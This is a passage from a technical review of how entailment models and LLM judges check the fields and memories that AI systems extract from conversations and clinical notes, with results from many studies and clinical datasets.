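The experiments on summaries are more useful for choosing a premise. The source documents had a median length of 3,458 characters, so an 800-character premise left out most of a typical document. Faujdar and Kadvani changed the length of the premise and then tried scoring the document passage by passage:

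| Premise | Median tokens | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 85 | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 168 | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 329 | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 629 | 0.577 |
| All passages of 800 characters, SummaC-style score | – | 0.683 |

More text helped until the premise passed the 512 tokens the model is configured for. Past that point the model still ran, but its judgements got worse. Flan-T5 kept improving up to about 1,000 tokens in the television test, so the best passage length depends on the model and needs testing for each one.

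Passage-by-passage scoring did best but took about twenty times as many model calls. Using the lowest sentence score in each summary instead of the average reduced the AUC to 0.633, which was still higher than any single premise gave.

On an Apple M4 laptop, the entailment model scored 3.9 items per second. A ten-minute call might fill ten passages of 800 characters. Checking 30 fields against all ten would take 300 comparisons, or a little over a minute at that speed. That is fast enough for a record that someone reviews after the call, but probably too slow for one that must be ready as soon as the call ends.

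### When the patient takes something back

The metoprolol field from the invented call shows what can go wrong when only the highest score counts. The hypothesis is "The patient currently takes metoprolol", and the scores below are illustrative, not measurements:

| Passage | Entailment probability |
|---|---|
| "I take metoprolol every morning" | 0.97 |
| "Actually, I stopped that in March" | 0.02 |
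| **Highest** | **0.97** |

The outdated field passes even at a threshold of 0.95, because taking the maximum discards the retraction's score of 0.02. Averaging the passages' scores would not help, because most of a call is about other things and even well-supported fields would get a low average. SummaC's trained layer can't solve the problem either. It receives the number of passages with each score but not their order, which is needed to distinguish a drug the patient stopped from one they restarted.

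Checking against a single turn can also flag the correct field. "Metoprolol: stopped in March" depends on the second remark, which refers to the drug only as "that", so a checker that reads only this remark may well choose neutral. The check would then accept the wrong field and flag the right one. A window that covered both remarks could fix this, but they are several minutes apart, too far for the five-line windows that Sung and colleagues used.

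### Remedies, and which ones have evidence

One remedy is for the checker to find the turn that most strongly supports the hypothesis, compare the hypothesis with everything the same speaker says later, and flag the field if any contradiction probability exceeds a second threshold. This exact rule appears to be untested on extracted fields. The closest evidence comes from *I like fish, especially dolphins*, in which Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect when a speaker contradicts something they said earlier.

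One study compared two kinds of premise. One model read the whole dialogue so far, while another compared the last turn with each earlier turn by the same speaker and kept the highest contradiction probability. The whole-dialogue model was more accurate on dialogues like those in training (96.9% against 93.2%), but less accurate on conversations between people and chatbots (70.0% against 84.7%). When the researchers deleted the turns that the last one contradicted, the whole-dialogue model usually still reported a contradiction, so it was right in only 34.4% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the turn-by-turn model.

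However, these test sets contained equal numbers of contradictory and consistent dialogues. In the full chatbot conversations, only 381 of 8,933 turns were contradictions. The best model found 74% of them, but only 24% of the turns it flagged were contradictions, which implies about 900 false alarms. The method also misses contradictions that depend on a pronoun referring to something the other speaker mentioned.

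General entailment models may do even worse. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that a widely used one, BART-large trained on MultiNLI, gives unrelated text contradiction probabilities of about 0.99. With that model, the rule would flag nearly every field. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found many false contradictions when a model compared claims with Wikipedia pages about a different subject. The model seemed unable to tell whether the two texts were about the same thing. Comparing only later turns that name metoprolol would reduce these false alarms, but it would also skip "I stopped that in March", which doesn't name the drug.

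Another remedy is to give the model the conflicting passages together. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this on contracts in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*. Their model first scored every sentence of the contract separately. It then scored the hypothesis again, using the five most supportive and the five most contradictory sentences together as one premise. The average F1 for entailment and contradiction rose from 0.415 to 0.528, although the model had not been trained on contracts.

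This is the most promising result for a small model, but it was measured on contracts, where a later passage rarely retracts an earlier one. Schuster and colleagues also ran each case twice, once with the supportive sentences first and once with the contradictory ones first, and averaged the results. A version for conversations should instead keep the passages in their original order, and it would need its own test.

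Weighting passages by relevance is a milder change. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) checked scientific claims by adding up the entailment and contradiction probabilities of five retrieved sentences, each weighted by its relevance. This gave an F1 of 0.724, compared with 0.645 for taking the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities and 0.571 for using the top sentence alone. In the metoprolol case, both remarks are relevant, so the weighted sums could be almost equal. The checker would then mark the field as doubtful instead of confidently passing it, which is an improvement, but the weights don't show which remark came last.

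An LLM judge given the whole transcript sees both remarks but may still rely on the wrong one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two language models short lists of numbered facts and told them that higher-numbered facts replace lower-numbered ones. When the list contained the newest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When an outdated version replaced one of the unrelated facts, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in every new error the model gave the outdated value. Both models are small, and the larger one did far better, so the strongest current models may rarely make this mistake. Many of the outdated facts were also true in the real world, which probably made the models more likely to choose them.

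A checker can also favour an outdated statement because the user emphasised it or because the check itself presupposes it. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user calls online-only study "non-negotiable" and later accepts hybrid programmes in passing. A judge that relies on emphasis would keep the old requirement. *STALE* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, found that models are highly susceptible to questions that presuppose outdated information. A field check is similar to such a question, since the checker is given the outdated value and asked whether the conversation supports it.

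Another option is to record when each value came up and use a fixed rule to choose the latest. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, stores facts as triples, and a new value for the same subject and relation retires the old one. On software facts that change, such as settings and version numbers, this method answered 95–100% of questions correctly, compared with 20–47% for ordinary retrieval. Those facts came from tidy templates, and Yadav identifies extraction as the bottleneck for messier language. If the extractor misses "I stopped that in March", the rule keeps the old value.

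The latest remark may also describe an older event. A patient might mention near the end of a call that they stopped metoprolol for a week years ago. If the nurse reads "metoprolol, daily" from an old chart, that should not overwrite the patient's correction. *CIG* (2026), a system that tracks claims in group discussions, avoids such overwrites by letting a contradiction replace an earlier claim only if both come from the same speaker.

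The evidence for such rules in conversation is weak. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system in which a language model lists the candidate facts and a separate step picks the current one. The system gained 10.8 percentage points on average where facts had explicit version numbers, but nothing on LongMemEval, a test built on long interactions with chat assistants.

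A system can ask the speaker to confirm a value during the call, but not when it works from a transcript afterwards. Form Fill reads high-stakes values such as medication names and dates back to the patient, and records only the ones that the patient explicitly confirms. Mukherjee and colleagues accept a slightly longer call in return for fewer wrong records.

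## How much have such checks improved extracted records?

Few studies compare extracted records with and without a check. Two from 2026 do so for facts that chat assistants remember about their users. In one, the share of correct entries rose from 93.43% to 94.68%. In the other, the share of entries that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. Neither gain came from an off-the-shelf entailment model alone. An older study that tested such a model alone on dialogue found no clear improvement.

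### Checking what an assistant remembers

Chat assistants with long-term memory store short statements about the user, such as a job or a preference, and look them up in later conversations. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents ProMem, a system that writes such memories and checks them before storing them. It was tested mainly on *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long, artificially constructed conversations between users and an assistant. The benchmark includes about 15,000 facts that a system should remember and 3,467 questions that test whether it can use those memories. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, but a system stores "Dislikes parrots".

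In ProMem, GPT-4o-mini drafts the memories, and a completeness check adds events that the draft missed. The verification step then has four parts:

1. ProMem matches each entry to the most relevant turn of the conversation.
2. An entailment model trained on MultiNLI, roberta-large-mnli, compares the entry with that turn. If the label is entailment, the entry stays.
3. A language model splits every other entry into atomic claims, short statements that carry a single fact each. "Sarah has a meeting on Sep. 25 at the Oracle office" becomes one claim about the meeting, one about its date and one about its place. The entailment model compares each claim with the same turn.
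4. Claims that fail again go to a language model, which sees the turn and either revises or discards each claim.

Yang and colleagues ran ProMem with and without this whole step:

| Measure | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Stored entries that are correct | 93.43% | 94.68% |
| Reference facts captured | 80.84% | 81.37% |
| Questions answered correctly | 60.35% | 63.43% |
| Hallucinated answers | 21.40% | 17.43% |
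| Omitted answers | 18.25% | 19.14% |

The share of wrong entries fell by about a fifth, from 6.57% to 5.32%, and hallucinated answers fell by a similar proportion. Most of the hallucinated answers that were eliminated became correct answers, but about a quarter became omissions. This change is worthwhile where an invented answer does more harm than a missing one.

### Which part of the step helped?

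The comparison can't show how much the entailment model contributed, because removing the step also removes the language model that revises claims. The entailment model can flag a wrong date, but only the reviser can correct it. The small rise in captured facts suggests that some revisions worked, since deleting entries cannot add facts. The ablation lacks the two versions needed to separate the contributions, one that deletes every failed claim and another that sends every entry to the reviser.

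Yang and colleagues also report that the step flagged 108 of 1,284 items (8.41%) as unsupported when GPT-4o-mini was the extractor, and 348 of 2,199 (15.83%) when Llama 3.1 8B was. The flagged items are not confirmed errors. In the ablation, the share of wrong entries fell from about 66 to 53 per 1,000. If the 8.41% rate also held there, the step would have flagged about 84 of every 1,000 entries, and only about 12 to 17 of those flags would have led to the correction or removal of a wrong entry. This estimate is rough because the two sets of entries may differ.

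The entailment model and the reviser receive only the matched turn, so a correct claim can fail the check because its evidence is in another turn. The reviser's prompt then describes the claim as potentially hallucinated and gives no option to keep it unchanged, although a revision could in principle reproduce it. The design can also miss errors, because an entry that the entailment model wrongly accepts never reaches the reviser. The outdated metoprolol field from the invented call would probably pass this way.

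The extractor also seems to matter more than the check. When Llama 3.1 8B extracted the entries and answered the questions, only 82.32% of ProMem's entries were correct. Mem0, another memory system, reached 82.56% with the same model, although it captured far fewer facts.

More accurate records don't always lead to better answers. MemOS stores more facts than ProMem but makes more mistakes. Only 86.25% of its entries were correct, yet it answered more of the questions correctly (67.23%).

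### User profiles from real chats

HaluMem's users are artificial, and real conversations appear harder to extract from. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had Llama 3.3 70B list lasting attributes of chat users, such as "user is a Java developer". Three annotators judged 1,983 attributes from 77 users. Of the users, 47 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 30 from three synthetic datasets. The annotators saw the conversation and the supporting excerpt, and chose between "Makes sense", "Maybe" and "Doesn't make sense". They judged an additional 22% of attributes from real chats problematic, compared with those from synthetic ones.

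The annotators often disagreed, and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.314. Such labels are an unreliable standard for training or testing a checker, and some of the checker's apparent error may be disagreement among annotators.

Zhang and colleagues compared five LLM judges with a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model. Given the same instructions as the annotators, the judges caught between 23% and 58% of the problematic attributes. The researchers then wrote a new prompt that warned about over-generalisation and insufficient evidence. The table shows the judges' results with this prompt, including false alarm rates calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

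| Checker | Precision | Error recall | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.564 | 0.425 | 0.484 | about 18% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.476 | 0.758 | 0.585 | about 44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.496 | 0.877 | 0.634 | about 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.476 | 0.932 | 0.630 | about 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.461 | 0.973 | 0.626 | about 62% |
| Trained RoBERTa | 0.591 | 0.926 | 0.726 | about 35% |

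GPT-5.4 caught almost all the problematic attributes but also flagged more than half of the acceptable ones. RoBERTa caught nearly as many problematic attributes with far fewer false alarms. The judges' scores imply a test set of only about 200 attributes, so a small difference between two judges is weak evidence that one is better.

RoBERTa's result is not evidence for off-the-shelf entailment models. The classifier reads two texts, the excerpt and the attribute, as an entailment model does, but the researchers trained it on their annotators' labels rather than an NLI dataset and weighted the training to favour recall over precision. The test attributes came from different users than the training attributes, but from the same extractor and annotators. A model trained only on MultiNLI would have had none of these advantages. A team with about a thousand labelled fields may do well to train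 its own checker.

In a smaller study of 250 attributes, Zhang and colleagues sent the attributes that RoBERTa flagged back to the extractor for revision. Average acceptance rose from 58% to above 90%, and they concluded that many extraction errors are recoverable.

A fair comparison of revising and deleting would count how many useful attributes survived, as well as the acceptance rate. If the classifier performed as it did on the test set, deleting every flagged attribute would have raised acceptance to about 92%, but only about 41% of the attributes would have remained. Revision can preserve more information, but it can also make an attribute so cautious that nobody would object to it. For example, "The user is learning French" might become "The user once asked for a French translation", which is accurate but much less useful.

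### Why people doubted the attributes

The annotators marked 1,225 attributes as uncertain or rejected. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to infer the main reason for each, so the categories are a model's reading of the annotators' doubts:

| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Over-generalisation | 53.9% | The extractor turned narrow or one-off evidence into a lasting trait |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The excerpt did not show enough support |
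| Confusion with the task | 16.1% | The extractor took the content of a task for a fact about the user |
| Attribute not standalone | 6.0% | The attribute described the current task, not the person |
| Other | 3.7% | – |

In the French example, which comes from the largest category, the user had asked for a single translation. Recording a chronic cough for a patient who only mentioned a cough is the same mistake. An entailment model trained on the "most likely true" standard may well accept such an unsupported inference.

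Task confusion is harder to detect from a short premise. In one case, an extractor recorded that a user had five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter mentioned it. If the premise contains only the letter, the claim looks well supported. The checker also needs the turn in which the user asks for a fictional letter.

The missing evidence category may overstate the extractor's errors, since it includes cases where the excerpt didn't match the attribute. Some of those attributes may have had support elsewhere in the conversation.

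### An entailment filter on its own

DeLucia, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Using Natural Language Inference to Improve Persona Extraction from Dialogue*, tested filtering extracted facts without revising them. Their extractor, a fine-tuned version of the language model BART, read lines from a fantasy role-playing dataset and produced facts about the characters. Every line in its training data came with such a fact, so it tended to invent one when a line revealed nothing about the character.

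The filter turned each fact into a rough sentence, such as "i want magic", and deleted the fact unless the line entailed it. DeLucia and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf DeBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and a version with further training on pairs of texts and personal facts. Two of the authors then judged the facts for ten characters. These are the results with the extractor's simplest way of generating text:

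| Filter | Facts accepted | Facts rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 338 | 194 | 64% |
| Off-the-shelf model | 27 | 18 | 60% |
| Model with further training | 49 | 23 | 68% |

So few facts remained after filtering that neither change in the share is reliable. Both filters lowered the share with two other text-generation methods. The off-the-shelf model removed 92% of the acceptable facts and 91% of the unacceptable ones, so it did no better than deleting facts at random.

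The wording of the hypotheses probably contributed to this, because joining the parts of a fact could produce sentences like "i has profession tour guide". Dušek and Kasner had already found with their templates that clumsy sentences mostly cause false alarms.

In the human evaluation, the authors compared each fact with a written description of the character. They accepted any fact that was reasonable for that character, such as a dragon's liking for venison, whether or not the line itself supported it. Some of the filter's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

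### Language models as gatekeepers

Other researchers have measured LLM judges that decide which memories to store. They did not test entailment models, but their results help put ProMem's small gain in context.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, asked a language model five times how strongly the context supports a fact, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stored the fact if the average was at least 0.7. They tested this on facts from real long-term conversations. They paired each correct fact with a copy in which they had changed one detail, such as "Sweden" to "Germany", so half of the candidate facts were wrong. They used 50 pairs from LoCoMo, a set of long two-person conversations, and 41 from Multi-Session Chat.

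With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, the share of stored facts that were wrong fell from 50% to 34.1% on LoCoMo and to 36.7% on Multi-Session Chat. On LoCoMo, the judge also rejected 42% of the correct facts, which Zhang and Li attribute to evidence that was implicit or spread over many turns. On Multi-Session Chat, where speakers state facts about themselves more directly, the judge rejected only 7% of the correct facts. On short synthetic texts, the share of wrong facts fell to 1.2% and the judge kept every correct fact. Tests on such texts can therefore greatly overstate how well a check will work on conversations.

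On the real conversations, filtering barely changed the answers to later questions. The researchers had put the correct facts into memory before the test, so a rejected fact was still available. On Multi-Session Chat, even a filter that accepted facts at random led to equally good answers.

Planted errors may not resemble the errors that extractors make. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, used 391 unedited memories that language models had written from LoCoMo and HaluMem conversations. Of these, 78 (20%) were unsupported or contradicted by the conversation. Three LLM judges accepted 59% to 90% of the 78, depending on the judge and the setup. Of all the memories they accepted, 14% to 19% were wrong, a modest improvement on 20%. The labels came mainly from language models, but human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

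One accepted pattern resembles the scan field from the invented call. In a HaluMem conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive circle of friends. In the stored memory, she is actively building the academy with her network's support. Neither the activity nor the link between her friends and the academy appears in the conversation.

Giving the judges more of the conversation helped them keep valid memories but didn't reliably help them reject bad ones. With Gemma as the judge, the share of bad memories accepted rose from 66.7% to 76.9%. An invented connection can apparently look justified when the premise contains several plausible facts.

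Splitting an entry into atomic claims can hide the same kind of error. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao found that Qwen3-30B detected 60.8% of unsupported relations when it judged the whole memory, but only 16.5% when it checked atomic claims. Gemma's detection rate fell from 93.7% to zero. In ProMem, an entry like the one about Sharon Brown might fail the first test and then pass once it is split into claims. This matters only if the system keeps the invented link when it recombines the claims.

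A much simpler check can produce a gain similar to ProMem's. In *Propose, Verify, Commit*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used word overlap to test whether a proposed memory had a basis in the message it came from. Removing this test lowered answer accuracy on group chats from 68.2% to 65.9%, a difference of about 17 questions out of 745. The lower figure lies within the full system's 95% confidence interval. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap cannot guarantee correct meaning and that the test may reject a heavily paraphrased update.

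### Why the gains cannot be averaged

The table restates the main results as the share of accepted entries that were correct. It also includes error recall and the false alarm rate where the published figures allow.

| Test and checker | Correct without check | Correct with check | Error recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMem: entailment model and LLM reviser | 93.4% | 94.7% | – | – |
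| User attributes: trained RoBERTa, then revision | 58% | above 90% | 93%* | 35%* |
| Fantasy characters: off-the-shelf DeBERTa | 64% | 60% | 91% | 92% |
| Fantasy characters: DeBERTa with further training | 64% | 68% | 88% | 86% |
| Planted errors in LoCoMo: LLM judge | 50% | 66% | 70% | 42% |
| Planted errors in Multi-Session Chat: LLM judge | 50% | 63% | 46% | 7% |
| Real memories: three LLM judges | 80% | 81–86% | 10–41% | 3–16% |

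\* From the classifier's test set, not the study of 250 attributes.

Averaging the rows would mix accuracy with plausibility, because "correct" means something different in almost every one. For ProMem, an entry is correct if it agrees with the benchmark's annotations. For user attributes, it is correct if annotators found it plausible, and for the fantasy characters, if it fits a written description.

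The records also differed in how accurate they were before checking. ProMem's entries were already 93.4% correct, so they could have gained at most 6.6 percentage points, while the user attributes could have gained up to 42. To predict the benefit for another record, a developer would therefore need the error rate of their own extractor, which can't be found in these studies.

Results also depend on what a system does when a check fails. ProMem revises or discards the claim, the personalisation study sends the attribute back to the extractor, and the other systems in the table reject whatever fails. Deleting entries can raise the share that are correct while making the record less complete, so a high share in the table doesn't necessarily mean a more useful record.

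Gains in question answering are even less direct evidence about extracted records. Chen, Choi and Durrett used entailment to choose which questions a system should answer, which improved the accuracy of the selected answers but did not correct any record. An organisation that extracts call-centre forms or medication lists would learn most by having people judge every field extracted from a sample of its own conversations, before and after the check, and count the correct fields the check removes.

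## How well does the check work on clinical conversations and notes?

LLM judges agree fairly well with clinicians on whether written medical notes support a statement. There is less evidence on checking a note's sentences against a transcript, and very little on checking fields extracted from a consultation. None of the clinical studies below ran an entailment model over another model's extracted fields and compared the record's accuracy with and without that check.

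The three uses have different premises, so a flag means something different in each:

| Hypothesis | Premise | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|
| Field from a consultation | The conversation | The speakers did not say it |
| Sentence in a clinical note | The transcript | Nobody said it, but the clinician may have seen or measured it |
| Statement about a patient | Earlier notes in the patient's record | The record does not contain it, but it may be new |

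The field "metoprolol: stopped in March" should pass a check against the invented call. If the clinic's last note still lists the drug as current, a check against the record would flag the field, even though the record needs updating, not the field. Good results in one setting are therefore weak evidence for another.

### Symptoms in Chinese consultations

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *KNSE*, used entailment to fill a field, not to check one. They worked with CMDD, a set of 2,067 Chinese conversations between doctors and patients that covers 160 symptoms. Each symptom that comes up has a status, which is positive, negative or unknown. Their system determines it in four steps:

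1. One model finds the symptoms mentioned in a window of five utterances, and another converts them to standard names.
2. The window becomes the premise, and a template produces the hypothesis "The patient has a [symptom]."
3. ChatGPT writes a short description of the symptom, which the system adds as background knowledge.
4. A model based on BERT reads all three texts and chooses a label. Entailment means the status is positive, contradiction means negative, and neutral means unknown.

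A prediction counts as correct only if both the symptom and its status are right. On single windows, KNSE reached an F1 of 83.57, and CANE, the best of the five other systems, reached 81.33. On whole dialogues, which are scored more strictly, KNSE reached 76.83 and CANE 75.20.

The entailment format alone doesn't explain this lead. When the researchers kept the three texts but used only BERT to classify them, F1 was 80.84, slightly below CANE. Most of the gain came from extra layers that pick out the relevant words in each utterance and follow the evidence from one utterance to the next. Leaving out the symptom descriptions lowered the score by only 0.64 points. The best version also replaced the words around the symptom's name with trained tokens that have no readable meaning. A readable hypothesis, "The patient has a [symptom]", scored only slightly lower, at 83.14.

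Results varied much more by status. The researchers also tested KNSE on diseases and symptoms that were absent from its training data. In these tests they gave it the correct symptoms, so the F1 scores measure only how well it recognised the status:

| Test set | Positive | Negative | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 89.6 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| New diseases | 86.5 | 72.7 | 71.4 |
| New symptoms | 83.4 | 69.8 | 66.5 |

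Recognising that a patient has a symptom was much easier than recognising a denial or an open question. This is a concern for medical records because fields such as "chest pain: absent" depend on telling these cases apart.

The results on new symptoms are more encouraging. An earlier system called MRC, which also classifies each symptom separately, fell to 74.2, 58.7 and 56.6 on the same test. KNSE's scores fell about half as much, although its extra layers and symptom descriptions may have helped as well as the entailment format. Developers often add slots to a schema before they have labelled examples for them, so a checker needs to handle slots it wasn't trained on.

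KNSE's label becomes the field and nothing else checks it, so a wrong label becomes a wrong entry. These scores therefore don't measure how well KNSE would check another model's output. A developer could run KNSE alongside an extractor and flag every disagreement, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. The benefit would depend on how often the two systems make the same mistake. KNSE also learned from almost 53,000 labelled windows of the same kind of conversation, an advantage that an off-the-shelf entailment model lacks.

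### Medical orders and their typical errors

The "scan: ordered" field from the invented call is a medical order, and orders are hard to extract. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) presents SIMORD, a dataset in which medically trained annotators listed every order for medications, lab tests, imaging and follow-up visits in a set of simulated consultations. Each order has a description, a type, the numbers of the turns that support it and, usually, a reason. The test set has 100 conversations with 255 orders.

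The researchers tried nine language models, and the best reached an F1 of 69.2 for finding the right orders, ignoring their details. The errors were invented orders and missed ones, and an entailment check could help only with the invented ones. Some orders were counted as missed only because a model had merged several lab tests that the doctor listed in one turn.

The same researchers got much better results with nurses' dictation. GPT-4.1 filled in hospital charts from dictated observations with an average F1 of 92.4 across three hospitals. The two tasks use different schemas and scores, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, a nurse dictating for the record probably leaves less to interpret than a doctor talking to a patient.

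SIMORD was also the basis of MEDIQA-OE 2025, a shared task in which 17 teams extracted orders from consultations. Karim and Uzuner (2025), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, used a Llama 4 model with one worked example in the prompt. They came fifth, with an average F1 of 37.8 across the four parts of an order, compared with 60.2 for the winners. Their system's mistakes show what a checker would have to deal with. They did not run an entailment check, so the last column below is reasoned from the definition of entailment:

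| Problem | Extracted | Reference | Should the check flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost timing and detail | "blood work" | White blood cell test in two to three weeks | No, because the vaguer order is still supported |
| Lost number | Reason: "to review lab results" | Reason: white blood cell count of 23,000 | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Wrong type | Follow-up: "two to three weeks" | Lab test in two to three weeks | Yes, if the hypothesis names the type |
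| Invented order | "email follow-up in one month" | No follow-up order | Yes |
| Partial evidence | Turn 100 | Turns 98 and 100 | The order is right, but the check may flag it |

The check is therefore best suited to catching invented orders and wrong types. If the extractor drops a date or number, the remaining text is usually still true, so the check may miss the omission. It should still flag a wrong number.

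Partial evidence is a problem for a checker that uses the turns an extractor cites as its premise because they are short and are supposed to contain the support. Karim and Uzuner's system often found the turn that confirmed an order but missed an earlier turn that gave the reason for it. A checker that read only the cited turn would then flag a correct reason as unsupported. Even the winning team had an F1 of only 63.0 for identifying the supporting turns. It would be safer to include several turns on either side of the cited one.

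Ordinary software can find missing fields without a language model. Among roughly 430 orders that the system extracted from the test set, 57 had no reason, 46 cited no turns and 20 had no description. A missing reason isn't always a mistake, because about a fifth of the annotated orders have none. Another 11 orders had descriptions containing text that did not appear in the transcript. These are the cases for an entailment check, although some may be acceptable paraphrases.

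### Note sentences and the transcript

Many clinics now use ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Checking such a note against the transcript is similar to checking extracted fields. The transcript is the premise in both cases, but the hypotheses from a note are already sentences.

Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, wanted to recover information that draft clinical notes leave out. Their method builds a knowledge graph, here a list of the medical concepts in the transcript, each linked to the turns that mention it. It then finds the concepts missing from the draft and prompts a language model to add them. The prompt quotes up to two turns for each concept and includes an instruction to add only what those turns support.

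Hossain and colleagues tried this on notes for 45 rehabilitation sessions. Across three models, the method added 4,703 claims, and an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 75.0% of them as entailed by the transcript. The share ranged from 72.0% to 77.3% by model. The remaining claims, almost 1,200, could be inventions, or they could be correct claims whose support the judge missed in a long transcript. The researchers say they cannot tell the two apart.

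Another part of their study suggests that judge error is a serious possibility. They split the therapists' own notes into 862 claims and asked five language models whether the transcript supported each one. All five gave the same answer for only 381 claims, or 44%. One of the five, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model and may account for many of the disagreements. Even so, the result for a given claim evidently depends a lot on which model checks it.

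By majority vote, the transcript supported 387 of the 862 claims (45%). Much of the rest was information that therapists had observed or measured without saying it aloud, such as how a patient walked or how much help they needed. A check against the transcript would flag most of these claims, although they may be accurate. An extractor given only the transcript has no such observations to draw on, so they can't explain its unsupported claims. But if clinicians can edit the record, the system must record which entries they wrote, or it will keep flagging their observations.

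The judgment of the added claims also depended on the premise. Against the therapists' notes, the revised drafts looked less accurate than the originals, with average precision falling from 26.3% to 22.0%. The therapists' notes had a median length of only 140 words, so they left out much of what people had said. A human-written note is therefore a poor substitute for the transcript when checking whether a model invented something.

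*ASCRIBE* measures both invention and omission in Thai consultations. Its authors, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), used one LLM judge to decide whether the transcript supports each statement in a generated note. Another judge decided whether the note contains each fact on a reference list, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had extracted from the transcript. They compared an ordinary prompt with their own, which makes the model list short facts, quote the evidence for each and rate its clinical importance before writing the note. On 44 real consultations, the results were:

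| Model and prompt | Statements supported by the transcript | Reference facts found in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary prompt | 86.6% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ASCRIBE prompt | 89.2% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 92.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4, ASCRIBE prompt | 98.3% | 62.6% |

With the new prompt, the share of unsupported statements from GPT-5.4 fell from 7.5% to 1.7%. This improvement came from changing how the model writes the note, not from filtering the result. A later check therefore has fewer errors to find, and a larger share of its flags are likely to be false alarms.

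The last column shows how much a note can omit while passing almost every entailment check. Some omissions are harmless because the reference list includes facts of little clinical value. But even in the three most important categories, the notes GPT-5.4 wrote with the ASCRIBE prompt contained only 74.6% of the facts.

Kalavantavanich and colleagues compared their judges with a physician and published detailed results for two that match lists of facts. In 23 consultations, one judge checked whether each of 651 extracted facts had a counterpart on a list that experts had prepared. Its agreement with the physician, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.764. The other judge looked for each of the 571 expert-approved facts among the extracted ones, and its kappa was 0.744.

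That is substantial agreement, but the judges were comparing short facts with short facts. Finding support in a conversation is probably harder, and outside an experiment there is no expert list to compare with. The researchers also had only one physician, so they could not measure how often physicians disagree with each other.

The physician's labels give a rough idea of the quality of the extracted facts. Of the 651 facts, 83.9% matched the expert list, 5.5% matched but added details, and 10.6% had no match on it. The unmatched facts aren't necessarily errors, because the transcript may support facts that the experts left out.

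Transcription errors lowered the scores of every model's notes on both measures when the researchers replaced the human transcripts with automatic ones. A small model trained with ASCRIBE's method scored 85% to 90% for supported statements on human transcripts, depending on its training data, but one version scored only 72.7% on automatic transcripts. The LLM judges that scored the notes were also used to reward the model during training, so even the higher scores may partly reflect the model learning what those judges accept.

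### Statements and the patient's record

*FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024), the largest clinical dataset in this group, contains 2,168 written notes from three US hospital systems, including nursing notes and discharge summaries. Four language models split each note into atomic facts. The researchers then formed 987,266 premise-hypothesis pairs. About half test whether the note entails one of the facts, to check for inventions. The others test whether the list of facts entails a sentence from the note, to check for omissions.

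GPT-4o labelled every pair, and clinical experts labelled a random sample of 1,036. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.96. If these figures treat entailment as the positive label, as is usual, the experts rejected 14% of the pairs that GPT-4o accepted (the residual error rate), and GPT-4o rejected 4% of the pairs that the experts accepted (the false alarm rate). The sample mixes both kinds of pair, so the rates for single facts may be different. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.67 on 100 pairs that two of them labelled.

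GPT-4o may have been especially likely to accept incorrect facts from a weak model. It classified about 84% of the facts that Llama 3 8B extracted from procedure and nursing notes as supported by those notes. When experts reviewed facts from 20 notes, they judged only 45% of Llama's to be correct. The review was small and included other types of note, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to justify having people check a sample of accepted facts, especially after changing the extractor.

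In this dataset, models also differed in how finely they split text into "atomic" facts. On discharge summaries, one model produced 1.55 facts per sentence and another only 0.60. Of 20 sets of facts that experts reviewed for completeness, only one contained everything in the note. Any score based on the share of supported facts therefore depends partly on how a model divides the text.

A patient's full record is much longer than a single note, so a checker has to find the relevant passages first. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits both the text under review and the patient's earlier notes into short statements. For each statement under review, it retrieves up to 50 related statements from the record, along with their dates and the type of note they came from. Llama 3.1 70B then labels each statement under review "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed".

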